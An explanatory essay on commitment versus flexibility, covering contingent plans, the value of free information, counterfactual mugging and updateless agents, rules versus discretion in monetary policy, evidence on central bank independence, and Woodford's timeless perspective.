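# Commitment versus flexibility: economic models of when to bind a future decision, and what they imply for updateless agents

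## When commitment and flexibility conflict

The trade-off between commitment and flexibility concerns how far to settle a future decision in advance. Commitment can protect against a choice that somebody will be tempted to make later, but it may prevent the use of facts learned in the meantime. A worker who locks savings away until retirement faces this trade-off, and so does a legislature that caps its own borrowing. Economists have modelled it for saving, inflation, public debt, investment and constitutions. Decision theorists meet a version of it when they ask whether a rational agent should stick to a policy that it judged best before it saw the evidence.

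In the simplest case, a planner chooses a rule based on its current aims, some information arrives, and an agent then makes one decision under the rule. The agent, who may be another person or the planner's later self, knows more than the planner did and may want something different. Commitment means removing or penalising some of the agent's choices in advance, and discretion means leaving the agent free to do what seems best at the time. Flexibility is the ability to let the decision depend on what the agent has learned. A judgement made before the information arrives is ex ante, and one made afterwards is ex post.

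Suppose a saver decides in January whether to lock a fund through December. The roof may start to leak before then. By the saver's January standards, spending the fund wastes 10 units of value if the roof is sound, and leaving it untouched wastes 20 if the roof leaks. The saver also expects to be weak in December and to spend an unlocked fund whether or not the roof leaks. The saver should therefore lock the fund if the chance of a leak is below one in three, and leave it open if the chance is higher. At one in four, locking the fund loses 5 units on average and leaving it open loses 7.5. At four in ten, the losses are 8 and 6.

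A third option, the plan "spend if the roof leaks, otherwise keep", beats both and loses nothing. It leaves the December self no freedom, but the act still depends on the news. A plan like this, which assigns an act to every contingency, is called a contingent plan, and commitment and flexibility do not conflict wherever one is available.

In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow prove a general version of the point. For any set of acts and any question with a definite answer, they let the planner choose any rule for how the act depends on the answer. With two acts and a yes-or-no question, there are four such rules, two of which pick the same act whatever the answer. Because the rules include every unconditional choice, the best rule cannot be worse than the best unconditional choice. The proof requires little more than that the planner can rank the options consistently. Nobody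 has to learn the answer, since a machine could sense the leak and release the money.

### Why the complete plan may be out of reach

If the bank could see the saver's roof, it could write the contingent plan into the terms of the account. If only the saver can see it, a tempted saver will report a leak every December, even when there is none. *Commitment vs Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person whose desire to consume now varies from period to period for reasons that no outsider can observe. In that paper's model, if an outsider could observe and verify those shifts, a contract could depend on them directly and reach the best result by the ex ante standard, with no room for temptation. When the information is private, the planner can use it only by giving the agent some freedom, which the agent may then abuse.

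The work of making a complete plan is another obstacle, because someone has to describe every contingency and find the best act in each. Twenty yes-or-no facts combine into 1,048,576 contingencies. Economists who study contracts have long used this burden to explain why real contracts leave so many cases out.

A plan may also omit a contingency because the planner never thought of it. Unlike an omission due to drafting costs, this one can't be fixed by spending more time on the draft. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that neither drafting costs nor unforeseen contingencies need matter as much as economists had assumed. If the parties can attach probabilities to their possible future payoffs, they can contract on the payoffs and fill in the physical details after events have revealed them. Tirole's (1999) survey, *Incomplete Contracts*,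 identifies a tension in the usual models between the rationality they grant the parties and the contracting costs they impose on them. Maskin and Tirole's argument is strong against a model in which people forecast their payoffs perfectly but cannot describe the events behind them. It is much weaker for a planner whose payoff forecasts are wrong because they omit a possibility altogether.

Finally, something has to hold the agent to the plan. If the bank releases the money to any customer who insists, the January instructions change nothing. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) gives debt as an example of a commitment that works: "Inability to default is the force of the precommitment."

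### When free information cannot hurt

None of these obstacles would matter to a single agent whose aims stay the same, because it could leave the decision open, wait for the news and then choose. I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to do better if the evidence might change its choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces earlier versions of this result to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

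Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a horse race. Horses A and B are equally likely to win. A bet on either pays 1 dollar if the horse wins and loses 2 dollars if it doesn't, so each bet has an expected value of minus 50 cents and the bettor should stay out. Suppose the bettor first hears an accurate weather forecast. Rain and sunshine are equally likely, and A has a three-in-four chance of winning in the rain and B has the same chance in the sun. After either forecast, one of the bets has an expected value of plus 25 cents, so hearing the forecast raises the bettor's expected winnings from zero to 25 cents. The forecast can never lower expected winnings, because the bettor can choose the best act for each forecast, including the act they would have chosen without it.

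The theorem does not guarantee that looking will turn out well, because true evidence can mislead. It also rests on assumptions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that looking must not change the thing looked at or the acts available afterwards. Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello, charged with keeping a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. Another is that the agent must be certain it will respond properly to what it learns. It must conditionalise (set the new probability of each claim to its old probability given the evidence) and then choose the best act by the new probabilities. A person who expects to revise correctly and then pick the worst option has good reason not to look. Neth adds that an agent that always revises correctly may still be unsure that it will, since a stroke could impair its reasoning, and that this doubt alone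 can make it rational to turn down free information.

Other assumptions concern the form of the evidence and of the agent's beliefs. The proof treats an observation as the complete answer to some question, and Ahmed and Salow describe a case where it may not be. An unmarked clock has a hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and the observer can tell its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so an even number now looks twice as likely as an odd one. The observer will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and will lose. At every position, looking leads the observer to favor the wrong parity in this way, so an observer who knows the set-up should decline to look. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also fails for agents whose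 beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, at least on the plausible existing accounts of how such agents should choose.

For a planner, though, the most important assumption is that the same aims govern both the decision to learn more and the choice that follows. Neth's version of the proof holds the utility function fixed throughout. Neth notes that Good found in 1974 that the argument fails when one person decides whether somebody else should learn more before choosing. A planner whose later self wants different things is in much the same position, because more information still makes a better choice possible, but a decision-maker with different aims will use it.

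### Three sources of later disagreement

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when it is made but not when the time comes to act. Time inconsistency can arise in at least three ways, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The agent's tastes may have changed. Strotz considers a person spreading a fixed stock of consumption over time. At date τ, the person gives consumption at date t a weight λ(t − τ), which depends on how far off t is. This weight changes as t approaches, unlike a weight tied to the calendar, such as the extra value someone puts on champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday. The best plan at date 0 makes λ(t) times the marginal utility of consumption equal at all dates. When the person replans at date τ, λ(t − τ) replaces λ(t), which generally makes a different plan best. The two plans always agree only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means discounting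 the future at a constant rate. In this case, which Strotz calls harmony, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same whether the person judges in 1956 or in 1957.

Outside the harmony case, people who fail to see the problem keep abandoning their plans. Those who see it can precommit, or they can practise what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those they will carry out. Strotz sees precommitment in Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest, and in his own choice to receive a nine-month salary in twelve instalments. He is puzzled that people do not precommit more often, and he attributes this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which also makes people willing to pay to keep their options open. Strotz thus identified the drawback of commitment in 1955, but only in prose, because his equations leave uncertainty out.

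Strotz also does not assume that the earlier self is right. He compares a person over time to a line of brothers, each of whom inherits the family estate from the last and controls it until he dies, and he doubts that an outsider could say whose wishes should count. So if the agent wants something different from what the planner would want with the same information, calling that difference a "bias" takes the planner's side.

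Disagreement can also come from other people's expectations, even when tastes don't change. A firm would like a possible rival to believe that entering the market will start a price war. If the rival enters anyway, cutting prices would only lose the firm money, so it no longer wants to carry out the threat. The firm cares about profit throughout, but once the rival has entered, the threat can no longer deter it. Central banks that promise low inflation face the same kind of problem.

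The remaining source is evidence. In a survey of economic work on changing utility functions, Shefrin (2025) counts two kinds of behaviour as dynamic inconsistency: repeatedly putting off a task, and making contingency plans about risks but changing one's mind as the contingencies play out. An agent can do the second even if its tastes never change, because it learns which contingency it is in.

### Counterfactual mugging

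The standard illustration comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post by Vladimir Nesov (2009) on a rationality forum. A completely honest being that can predict people's choices tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. If the coin lands tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. (The original swaps heads and tails.) The coin has landed heads, and the predictor explains all this and asks for the money.

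Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of 10,000 dollars minus half of 100, or 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen heads, paying costs 100 dollars and brings in nothing, so refusing is better. The agent values money as it did before, and it has reasoned correctly from true evidence. Nesov also rules out the easy reasons for paying, since the agent will never meet the predictor again and hears of the game only after the toss, too late to arrange for a third party to penalize it for refusing.

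Readers of the post disagreed about what this proves. One offered a more everyday case in which a neighbour spends 100 dollars on a lottery ticket for someone, the ticket loses, and the neighbour asks for the money back. Most people would pay, but another reader objected that they have to go on living next door to the neighbour. Those who would pay the predictor argue that an agent that wants to be the kind that pays on heads has to pay when heads comes up. Those who would refuse answer that the coin has already landed and nothing the agent does now can bring the 10,000 dollars back.

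Good's theorem also does not apply to this case. In the proof, an act is evaluated, given some evidence, by its results in the situations that evidence leaves open, but here the act on heads fixes the payoff on tails, which the evidence has ruled out. Choosing the best act separately for each side of the coin therefore does not produce the best plan. An agent that had to answer before seeing the coin would agree to pay and would expect 4,950 dollars, while one that looks first and then does what seems best expects nothing. Skyrms had already found that the theorem can fail when a predictor is involved, at least under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind.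 An agent that follows evidential decision theory would decline to look inside the box before choosing, because after looking it would take both the box and the thousand dollars, which is a sign that the box is empty.

### The updateless agent

An updateless agent ranks whole policies by its prior, the probabilities it started with, and then does whatever the best policy prescribes for its situation, even where its current evidence favours another act. A policy is a contingent plan, with an act for every observation. The agent pays in counterfactual mugging because it still counts the tails branch after heads has come up. It does respond to what it sees, though the name leads some people to think otherwise. One of Nesov's readers made this mistake, and another replied that such an agent can act differently in different circumstances. For example, it will carry an umbrella when it sees rain,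 because "umbrella if it rains" was part of the best policy.

Which policy ranks highest depends on the agent's prior. Another reader of the post imagined a second predictor, which pays 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Let p be the chance of meeting the second predictor instead of the first. In advance, paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below about one third. An agent whose prior put p at one tenth will pay when the first predictor asks, and one whose prior put it at one half will refuse, even though both are now certain which predictor they have met.

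An updateless agent fixes a policy early by settling, at some date, the probabilities it will use to rank policies from then on. This requires no contract or announcement. The agent still uses later evidence to determine which part of the policy applies, but not to change which policy counts as best. If it fixes its policy before the coin lands, it pays on heads, but if it waits until it has seen heads, it refuses. An earlier date therefore lets the agent collect on more bets of this kind, but makes it rely on probabilities formed when it knew less.

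An updateless agent would lose nothing by committing to a policy early if its prior covered every possibility sensibly and it could work out the whole policy without effort, because the policy would already contain the right response to every discovery. The agent also needs no court to verify its private observations or enforce the plan, because its own way of deciding does both. But it still has to compute the policy, and it may later conceive of possibilities that its prior left out, which philosophers call awareness growth. Decision theorists disagree about how early the agent should fix its policy, and the answer depends largely on how serious these two limits are.

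## The case for binding policy in advance

The main economic argument for binding policy concerns decisions that other people try to anticipate. People act this year on what they expect a government to do next year. By next year those actions are in the past, and a government that does what is best from then on ignores how expectations of its choice influenced them. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this can leave everyone worse off, even when the government understands the economy and wants what its citizens want.

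### Why optimal control fails

Kydland and Prescott criticised the use of optimal control, a method for steering a system over time, to plan an economy. At each date the controller picks the best action given the current state, assuming that it will choose the same way later. This works for a rocket, because its path today does not depend on where the pilot will steer tomorrow, but it fails for an economy, because firms invest less today if they expect higher taxes tomorrow.

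In the two-period version of the argument, the government sets policies p₁ and p₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures social welfare. In the second period x₁ has already happened, so the government chooses p₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂p₂) = 0.

A government choosing the whole plan at the start would add a term for the effect of p₂ on first-period decisions:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

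The two choices agree only if this term is zero, meaning either that people's early decisions don't respond to later policy or that those responses don't affect welfare. Otherwise the best plan is time-inconsistent.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. Once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their cost. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. If the government could commit to leaving the houses unprotected, nobody would move in, and it would never have to carry out the threat. A law against building on the plain would also work.

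Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that policy would invent less. Hardly anyone recommends cancelling patents once the inventions exist. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, given the incentive it creates and the cost of the monopoly. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to choose monetary and tax policy the same way, by comparing the effects of whole rules.

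They also simulated a government that adjusts a tax credit for investment. The government estimates how firms invest and chooses the credit policy that would be best if that behaviour stayed fixed. Firms then adapt, and the government repeats the process. In one run the first two rounds helped, but performance later declined, and the process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. The difference was roughly equivalent to missing every target by 10 per cent. In another run the swings grew with each round. These runs used plausible parameter values rather than values fitted to the history of any economy, so they show that the failure is possible but not that it is common.

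The problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices shaped earlier expectations, even though each policymaker in the model considers the entire future. Kydland and Prescott therefore recommended simple rules, which make deviations easy to spot, and suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. They also found that the best rule of a given type depended on conditions at the start, so a government that reconsidered later would want a different one. The later idea of a "timeless perspective" addresses this difficulty.

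### The inflation bias

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced the argument to a formula. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected when they agreed wages or bought bonds. Society's loss is

L = aπ²/2 − λ(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the cost of inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which shrinks the government's debts and makes labour cheaper for firms whose wages are already set, so they hire more. Barro and Gordon calculated that, with about 1 trillion dollars of US public debt outstanding in 1981, one extra point of unexpected inflation was worth about 10 billion dollars to the government. They count these as benefits to society because other policies, such as income taxes and unemployment benefits, already distort the economy and hold employment below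 its best level.

A policymaker with discretion takes expected inflation, πᵉ, as given and raises inflation until the marginal cost, aπ, equals the marginal benefit, λ. Inflation is therefore λ/a. People can do the same calculation, so they expect λ/a and are not surprised. Output does not rise, and society bears a loss of λ²/(2a). If the policymaker can make a binding promise of zero inflation, people expect zero and the loss is zero.

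With a = 1 and λ = 4, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Situation | Expected inflation (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Binding zero-inflation rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise inflation after people trust a promise of zero | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| Zero inflation when people expect 4% | 4 | 0 | 16 |

A single surprise gives the best result in the table, so people don't believe an unenforced promise of zero inflation. The last row shows why a policymaker cannot easily escape from discretion by delivering zero inflation anyway. If people expect 4 per cent and have set wages accordingly, doing so raises unemployment and doubles the loss.

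The policymaker in this model shares the aims of a representative citizen throughout, and nobody has selfish or changing tastes. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasizes how surprising the result was. People have always complained about greedy rulers and conflicting interests, but Kydland and Prescott found a problem that arises even in a society of identical households.

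### Friedman's older argument

Milton Friedman had argued for monetary rules decades earlier, and came to favour one under which the money supply grows by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the state of the economy. He argued that a central bank recognises a recession late and that its response takes effect later still, after a delay that nobody can predict well, so the stimulus may arrive during the next boom. When policy moves output about as much as the business cycle does, it makes output steadier only if its correlation with the cycle is below −0.5, so a central bank whose timing is only slightly better than chance makes output less steady.

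*Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* identifies a gap in this older case. If steady money growth is the best policy, a central bank with discretion can adopt it, and can drop it if something better turns up. Discretion therefore looked at least as good as any rule until 1977, when Kydland and Prescott showed that the freedom to depart from a policy can itself do harm, because people take that freedom into account.

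Friedman's argument weakens as forecasting improves, but Kydland and Prescott's does not, because it already assumes that policymakers know the timing and size of their policies' effects. Friedman also argues against reacting to news at all, whereas Kydland and Prescott's argument allows a plan that responds to anything observable, as long as people can rely on it. They still recommended constant money growth and constant tax rates for the time being, but only because economists lacked a tested theory of the business cycle, which was close to Friedman's own reason.

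### Reputation and restraint

One objection is that a central bank may keep its word without a rule because it will need people's trust later. In Barro and Gordon's model of this, from the same paper, people believe the bank's announced inflation rate as long as last year's inflation matched their expectations. If the bank surprises them, they expect the discretionary rate for one year and then trust the bank again.

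In the numerical example, breaking a promise of zero inflation gains 8 this year and loses 8 next year. Any bank that values next year less than this one will break the promise, so people won't believe it. A less ambitious promise is easier to keep. Breaking a promise of inflation π* gains (4 − π*)²/2 now and loses (16 − π*²)/2 next year. If the bank weights next year's losses by q, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is 4(1 − q)/(1 + q). With q at 0.9, this is about 0.2 per cent and the annual loss is 0.02, so a patient bank can get nearly all the benefit of a binding rule. With q at 0.5, the rate is 1.3 per cent and the loss is 0.9.

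But reputation is least reliable in an emergency. Barro and Gordon expect q to fall during wars, when governments also have most to gain from surprise inflation. Which promises are credible also depends on how long people stay distrustful after a surprise. If they never trusted the bank again, a promise of zero inflation would be credible for any q of at least 0.5. If they forgave it at once, no promise below 4 per cent would be credible. Barro and Gordon admit they have no satisfactory way of choosing among these possibilities.

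McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, makes the more basic objection that economists have no reason to presume a central bank without a commitment device will behave in the way that produces the bias. Average money growth and the strength of the bank's response to recessions are separate choices, so a bank can ease policy in slumps, tighten it in booms and still keep average inflation low. McCallum concludes that flexibility and commitment need not conflict. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, similarly argued in a 1998 book, drawing on his experience there, that central bankers do not try to push unemployment below its natural rate. On this view, they don't feel the temptation that the theory attributes to them, so their λ in the formula is zero.

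The problem disappears if λ is zero. Otherwise, a banker who sees a gain of 8 available every year and always declines it has in effect made a commitment, enforced only by the banker's own way of deciding. An updateless agent does the same when it pays in counterfactual mugging. The difficulty for a central bank is that the public has to expect this restraint, including from future governors and the politicians who appoint them. Until it does, restraint means giving up 16 a year in the example instead of 8. McCallum's second point, repeated in *Crucial Issues Concerning Central Bank Independence*, makes the difficulty harder to dismiss. To the extent that a lack of commitment is a problem, it affects the government and the central bank together. A contract that penalises the governor for inflation does not solve it, because the government has the same motive to let inflation happen.

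### Evidence from central bank independence

Few countries have tied a central bank to a formula, so most of the evidence concerns a looser form of commitment, in which elected politicians hand monetary policy to an independent bank that keeps its discretion. In theory, this lowers inflation if the bank is less inclined than the politicians to create surprise inflation, as a "conservative" central banker would be.

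Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. They scored each central bank's independence from 1 to 4 by averaging two existing indexes based mainly on the bank's legal position. Germany and Switzerland scored 4, the United States 3.5, Spain 1.5 and New Zealand 1. They found an almost perfect negative correlation between these scores and average inflation. Independence had no relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not appear to harm either. They also thought their results weakened the case for fixed rules, since countries seemed able to avoid the inflation bias by insulating the bank from politics.

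The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) lists weaknesses in this comparison. Alesina and Summers did not control for other influences on inflation, and they combined years of fixed and floating exchange rates, although a country that pegs its currency has little control over its own inflation. Fuhrer (1997) found that independence explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in inflation in the same countries, and that the relationship was no longer statistically significant after controlling for other economic conditions. Campillo and Miron (1997) used only data from 1973 to 1994 and still found a large effect in 18 high-income countries. In several of the early studies, the feature that mattered was a limit on the central bank's lending to the government, which is closer to a binding rule than independence in general is. The rules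 for appointing governors mattered little.

Reverse causation is a more serious problem. Alesina and Summers themselves suggest that Germany's hyperinflation may have made Germans more hostile to inflation and therefore more willing to support an independent central bank. In the 1990s, Adam Posen similarly argued that opposition to inflation in financial markets may explain both low inflation and central bank independence, a criticism discussed in *Central bank independence* (2026), a survey of the evidence by Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank. If so, making a bank independent might achieve little without that opposition.

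A central bank's legal independence can also differ from its independence in practice, which Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti observed in 1992 depends on informal arrangements and personalities as well as the law. They found that in developing countries, legal independence did not predict lower inflation, but slow turnover of central bank governors did. The direction of causation is unclear, because governments may dismiss governors when inflation is high.

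Later researchers had many more reforms to study. In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) used a 0-to-1 index of central banks' legal independence from 1972 to 2023, with 134 countries in their main regressions. They followed each country over time, so permanent national differences, such as a long-standing dislike of inflation, could not drive the results. They also controlled for past inflation and for shocks common to all countries in a given year. A rise in the index from 0.25 to 0.75 was associated with a long-run fall in annual inflation of about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and about 10 points in developing ones. The full effect took around a decade.

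To address reverse causation, Athanasopoulos and colleagues predicted each country's central bank independence from its past level, the laws of neighbouring countries and recent participation in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme. When they related inflation to this predicted independence, the effect did not shrink. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it is not conclusive, because IMF programmes often come with spending limits that may reduce inflation directly. Much of the estimate also comes from extreme cases. When the researchers left out years with inflation above 50 per cent, their long-run coefficient for all countries fell from 12.9 to 5.4, although it remained statistically significant.

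Other recent results mostly point the same way. *Central Bank Independence and Monetary Policy Effectiveness in the Middle East* (2026), an IMF study that also covers Central Asia and the Caucasus, links independence to lower inflation, more strongly over time. A study on the European Central Bank's blog, described in the Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), measured credibility by how close inflation came to its official target. It estimated that an average-sized reform raised credibility by 6 per cent after ten years, a modest gain. Nagel, who has an interest in the question, concludes from the wider literature that independence lowers inflation, but that the effect varies between countries and is often smaller once researchers allow for reverse causation. A 2010 study Nagel cites found a significant effect in only a minority of more than 100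 countries.

Governments can also take back the control they gave up. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) cite a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that about 10 per cent faced political pressure in an average year, even some with strong legal protection. They also describe a "seesaw effect", in which a government grants independence by law and then recovers influence through its choice of governor.

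Nagel reports a new study by Frankovic and Karau of how markets reacted to President Trump's pressure on the Federal Reserve from 2025 onwards. Share prices and the dollar fell and gold rose, but market measures of expected inflation did not rise and may have fallen slightly. This fits poorly with the simple theory, in which a threat to central bank independence should raise expected inflation. Nagel thinks investors worried more about American institutions and growth than about prices.

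### What the basic model leaves out

The zero-inflation rule looks so good in the basic model partly because nothing happens that a policymaker would want to respond to. The benefit of surprise inflation, λ, is the same every year and everyone knows it, so a fixed rule gives up no useful information.

Barro and Gordon relax this assumption later in their paper. The benefit now varies from year to year, and the policymaker sees it after people have formed their expectations but before choosing inflation. Suppose a is still 1 and λ is equally likely to be 2 or 6. The best contingent rule sets inflation at −2 per cent when λ is 2 and at 2 per cent when λ is 6. People expect zero inflation, so inflation exceeds expectations only when λ is high and the surprise is most useful. The average loss is −2, compared with 0 under the fixed rule and 6 under discretion. The policymaker has to accept painful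 deflation in the low years because skipping it would raise expected inflation and reduce the benefit in the high years.

This contingent rule works only if people can check which kind of year it was. Barro and Gordon's example does not require anyone to have secret information, because it depends on people having to commit their money before λ is known. If only the policymaker could observe λ, it would report a high year every time, like the saver who always claims that the roof is leaking. Inflation would be 2 per cent every year, and people would come to expect it. The loss would be 2, and the fixed zero-inflation rule would do better.

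## The case for following the plan you would have chosen long ago

The best rule depends on conditions at the start, so someone who accepts Kydland and Prescott's argument still has to decide which date's plan to follow. Monetary economists have studied this problem most closely in a model where the central bank does not want output above its natural level, so it has no inflation bias but still gains from commitment.

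### The first-period exception

In the New Keynesian model, firms change their prices only now and then, so a firm setting a price today considers the inflation it expects later. Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, writes the resulting constraint on the bank as

π_t = βE_tπ_{t+1} + κx_t + u_t.

Here π_t is inflation in period t, and x_t is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level it would reach if all prices adjusted freely. E_tπ_{t+1} is the inflation that people in period t expect in the next period, β is a discount factor just below 1, and κ measures how strongly output affects inflation. The cost shock u_t, such as a rise in firms' mark-ups, raises inflation at any given level of output. The bank minimises the expected value, at date 0, of

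Σ βᵗ(π_t² + λx_t²),

where λ is now the weight on output. (In the inflation-bias formula, λ stood for the benefit of a surprise.)

To find the best plan, attach a multiplier φ_t to each period's constraint and minimise the expected value of

Σ βᵗ[½(π_t² + λx_t²) + φ_t(π_t − βπ_{t+1} − κx_t − u_t)].

Inflation in any period after the first appears in two constraints: its own period's, and the previous period's, as expected inflation. Differentiating with respect to π_t and x_t gives

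π_t + φ_t − φ_{t−1} = 0 and λx_t − κφ_t = 0.

The second condition means that φ_t = (λ/κ)x_t. Substituting this into the first gives the plan for every period from 1 onwards:

π_t = −(λ/κ)(x_t − x_{t−1}).

In period 0, φ_{t−1} is zero, because people formed last period's expectations before the bank made its plan and the bank can no longer influence them. The plan therefore starts with an exception:

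π_0 = −(λ/κ)x_0.

A bank with discretion, which chooses afresh each period, applies the exception every time.

Suppose κ and λ are both 0.5, and β is close enough to 1 that we can ignore discounting. A cost shock of one percentage point hits in period 0, and no shocks follow.

| Period | Inflation under the plan (%) | Output gap under the plan (%) | Inflation under discretion (%) | Output gap under discretion (%) |
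|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Under the plan, the bank holds output slightly below normal after the shock has passed. Firms expect prices to fall later, so they raise prices less in period 0. The total loss is 0.50, compared with 0.67 under discretion. Prices also return to their original level, whereas under discretion they stay 0.67 per cent higher permanently.

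By period 1, though, the shock is over and the promise has already had its benefit. Keeping to the plan will add another 0.125 to the loss. A bank that worked out a new optimal plan now would use the exception again, choose zero inflation and a zero output gap at once, and lose nothing. If firms foresee this, they will not hold back their prices in period 0, and the loss will be 0.67 after all.

The exception is easier to see if the bank wants output above its natural level. With the same numbers, no shocks and a target output gap of 1 per cent, discretion produces 1 per cent inflation forever. The best plan made today has inflation of 0.5 per cent in the first period, 0.25 in the second, and so on towards zero. The bank surprises people at the start and promises not to do it again. Svensson and Woodford (2003) observe in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*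 that "one last unexpected inflation" would be just as appealing later.

### Woodford's answer

Michael Woodford proposed a solution in 1999 and developed it in his 2003 book, *Interest and Prices*. He argued that the bank should adopt "the pattern of behavior to which it would have wished to commit itself" far in the past, given the random events since then (quoted in Dennis (2010), *When is Discretion Superior to Timeless Perspective Policymaking?*). Woodford calls this the timeless perspective. In the model, the bank uses the later-period formula from the start, setting x_{t−1} to the output gap it inherited. In the example with a target output gap of 1 per cent, inflation is zero in every period.

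Svensson and Woodford define a timelessly optimal rule as one that keeps the same form in every period and gives the best outcome available, subject to a constraint on how the economy starts. The constraint must be one the bank would choose to satisfy again later. In the example without shocks, only a starting inflation rate of zero meets this condition. A bank obliged to start at 1 per cent would plan to reduce inflation, so it would not choose 1 per cent again.

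Part of the case for such a rule is credibility. The bank wants people to expect it to follow the rule in future, and Svensson and Woodford argue that people are more likely to believe it will if it follows the rule now. They admit that they do not model what holds a bank to its commitment, but they think an institution is more likely to feel bound if its own analysis does not recommend an exception at each review.

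Woodford's most important argument for the present question is that a central bank should not work out a new optimal plan from scratch each time it revises its model of the economy. The bank should revise its model as data come in, but if it also starts a new plan each time, every plan will begin with a burst of inflation, and people will come to expect these bursts. Since some parameter estimate changes almost every quarter, the bank will always have an excuse to start again, and its commitment will amount to discretion.

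Woodford therefore proposes that the bank choose a new timelessly optimal rule whenever it revises its model. The new rule continues the old one if the revision is trivial. A genuine revision can change policy, but people have no reason to expect the change to go in any particular direction. This lets the bank use what it learns about the economy without exploiting expectations people have already formed.

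As Woodford notes, the rule also spares policymakers much of the work of drafting a complete plan. At each meeting, they look for an interest-rate path under which forecast inflation and the forecast change in the output gap satisfy the formula, which does not include the shocks. According to Dennis, Norway's central bank has used the timeless perspective to construct its published interest-rate forecasts.

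This does not remove the temptation to break the rule. *Nominal GDP Targeting* (McCallum, 2013) separates two problems that are both called time inconsistency. The first is that an ordinary commitment plan is "strategically incoherent", because repeating the analysis that produced it gives different instructions. The timeless rule avoids this problem but not the second, which is that in every period the bank could do better, given current conditions, by acting as it would under discretion. Something else must therefore hold the bank to the rule.

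### Is it the best rule on average?

The inherited output gap should have no influence in the first period and full influence in every later one. A rule that treats all periods alike has to compromise, and the timeless rule gives the inherited gap full influence throughout. Blake (2001), in *A Timeless Perspective on Optimality in Forward-Looking Rational Expectations Models*, and Jensen and McCallum in 2002 found that a slightly different rule has a lower average loss:

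π_t = −(λ/κ)(x_t − βx_{t−1}).

Woodford agrees that this rule does better on their test but objects to the test. Blake, Jensen and McCallum average over the starting conditions that each rule would produce in the long run, rather than starting from the economy's actual condition, so a rule may score well partly because its starting conditions are easier. If the bank instead judged rules of this form from its actual starting point, the best coefficients would depend on the output gap that day, and it would choose different ones at its next review. Woodford adds that the timeless rule is also optimal for an imaginary starting point, an output gap of zero.

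This dispute makes little practical difference, because with a quarterly β of 0.99, a common choice, the two rules differ by 1 per cent in the weight they place on last quarter's output gap.

### When discretion does better

The comparison with discretion is more damaging to the timeless rule. Suppose the bank in the numerical example adopts the rule just after a recession, with an inherited output gap of −0.5 per cent and no new shock. Discretion would produce no loss from then on, while the timeless rule produces a loss of 0.125. Keeping the promise in the earlier example caused the same loss, but that promise had already reduced inflation. In this case, firms set last period's prices without expecting any restraint, so the bank takes the loss without having had the lower inflation.

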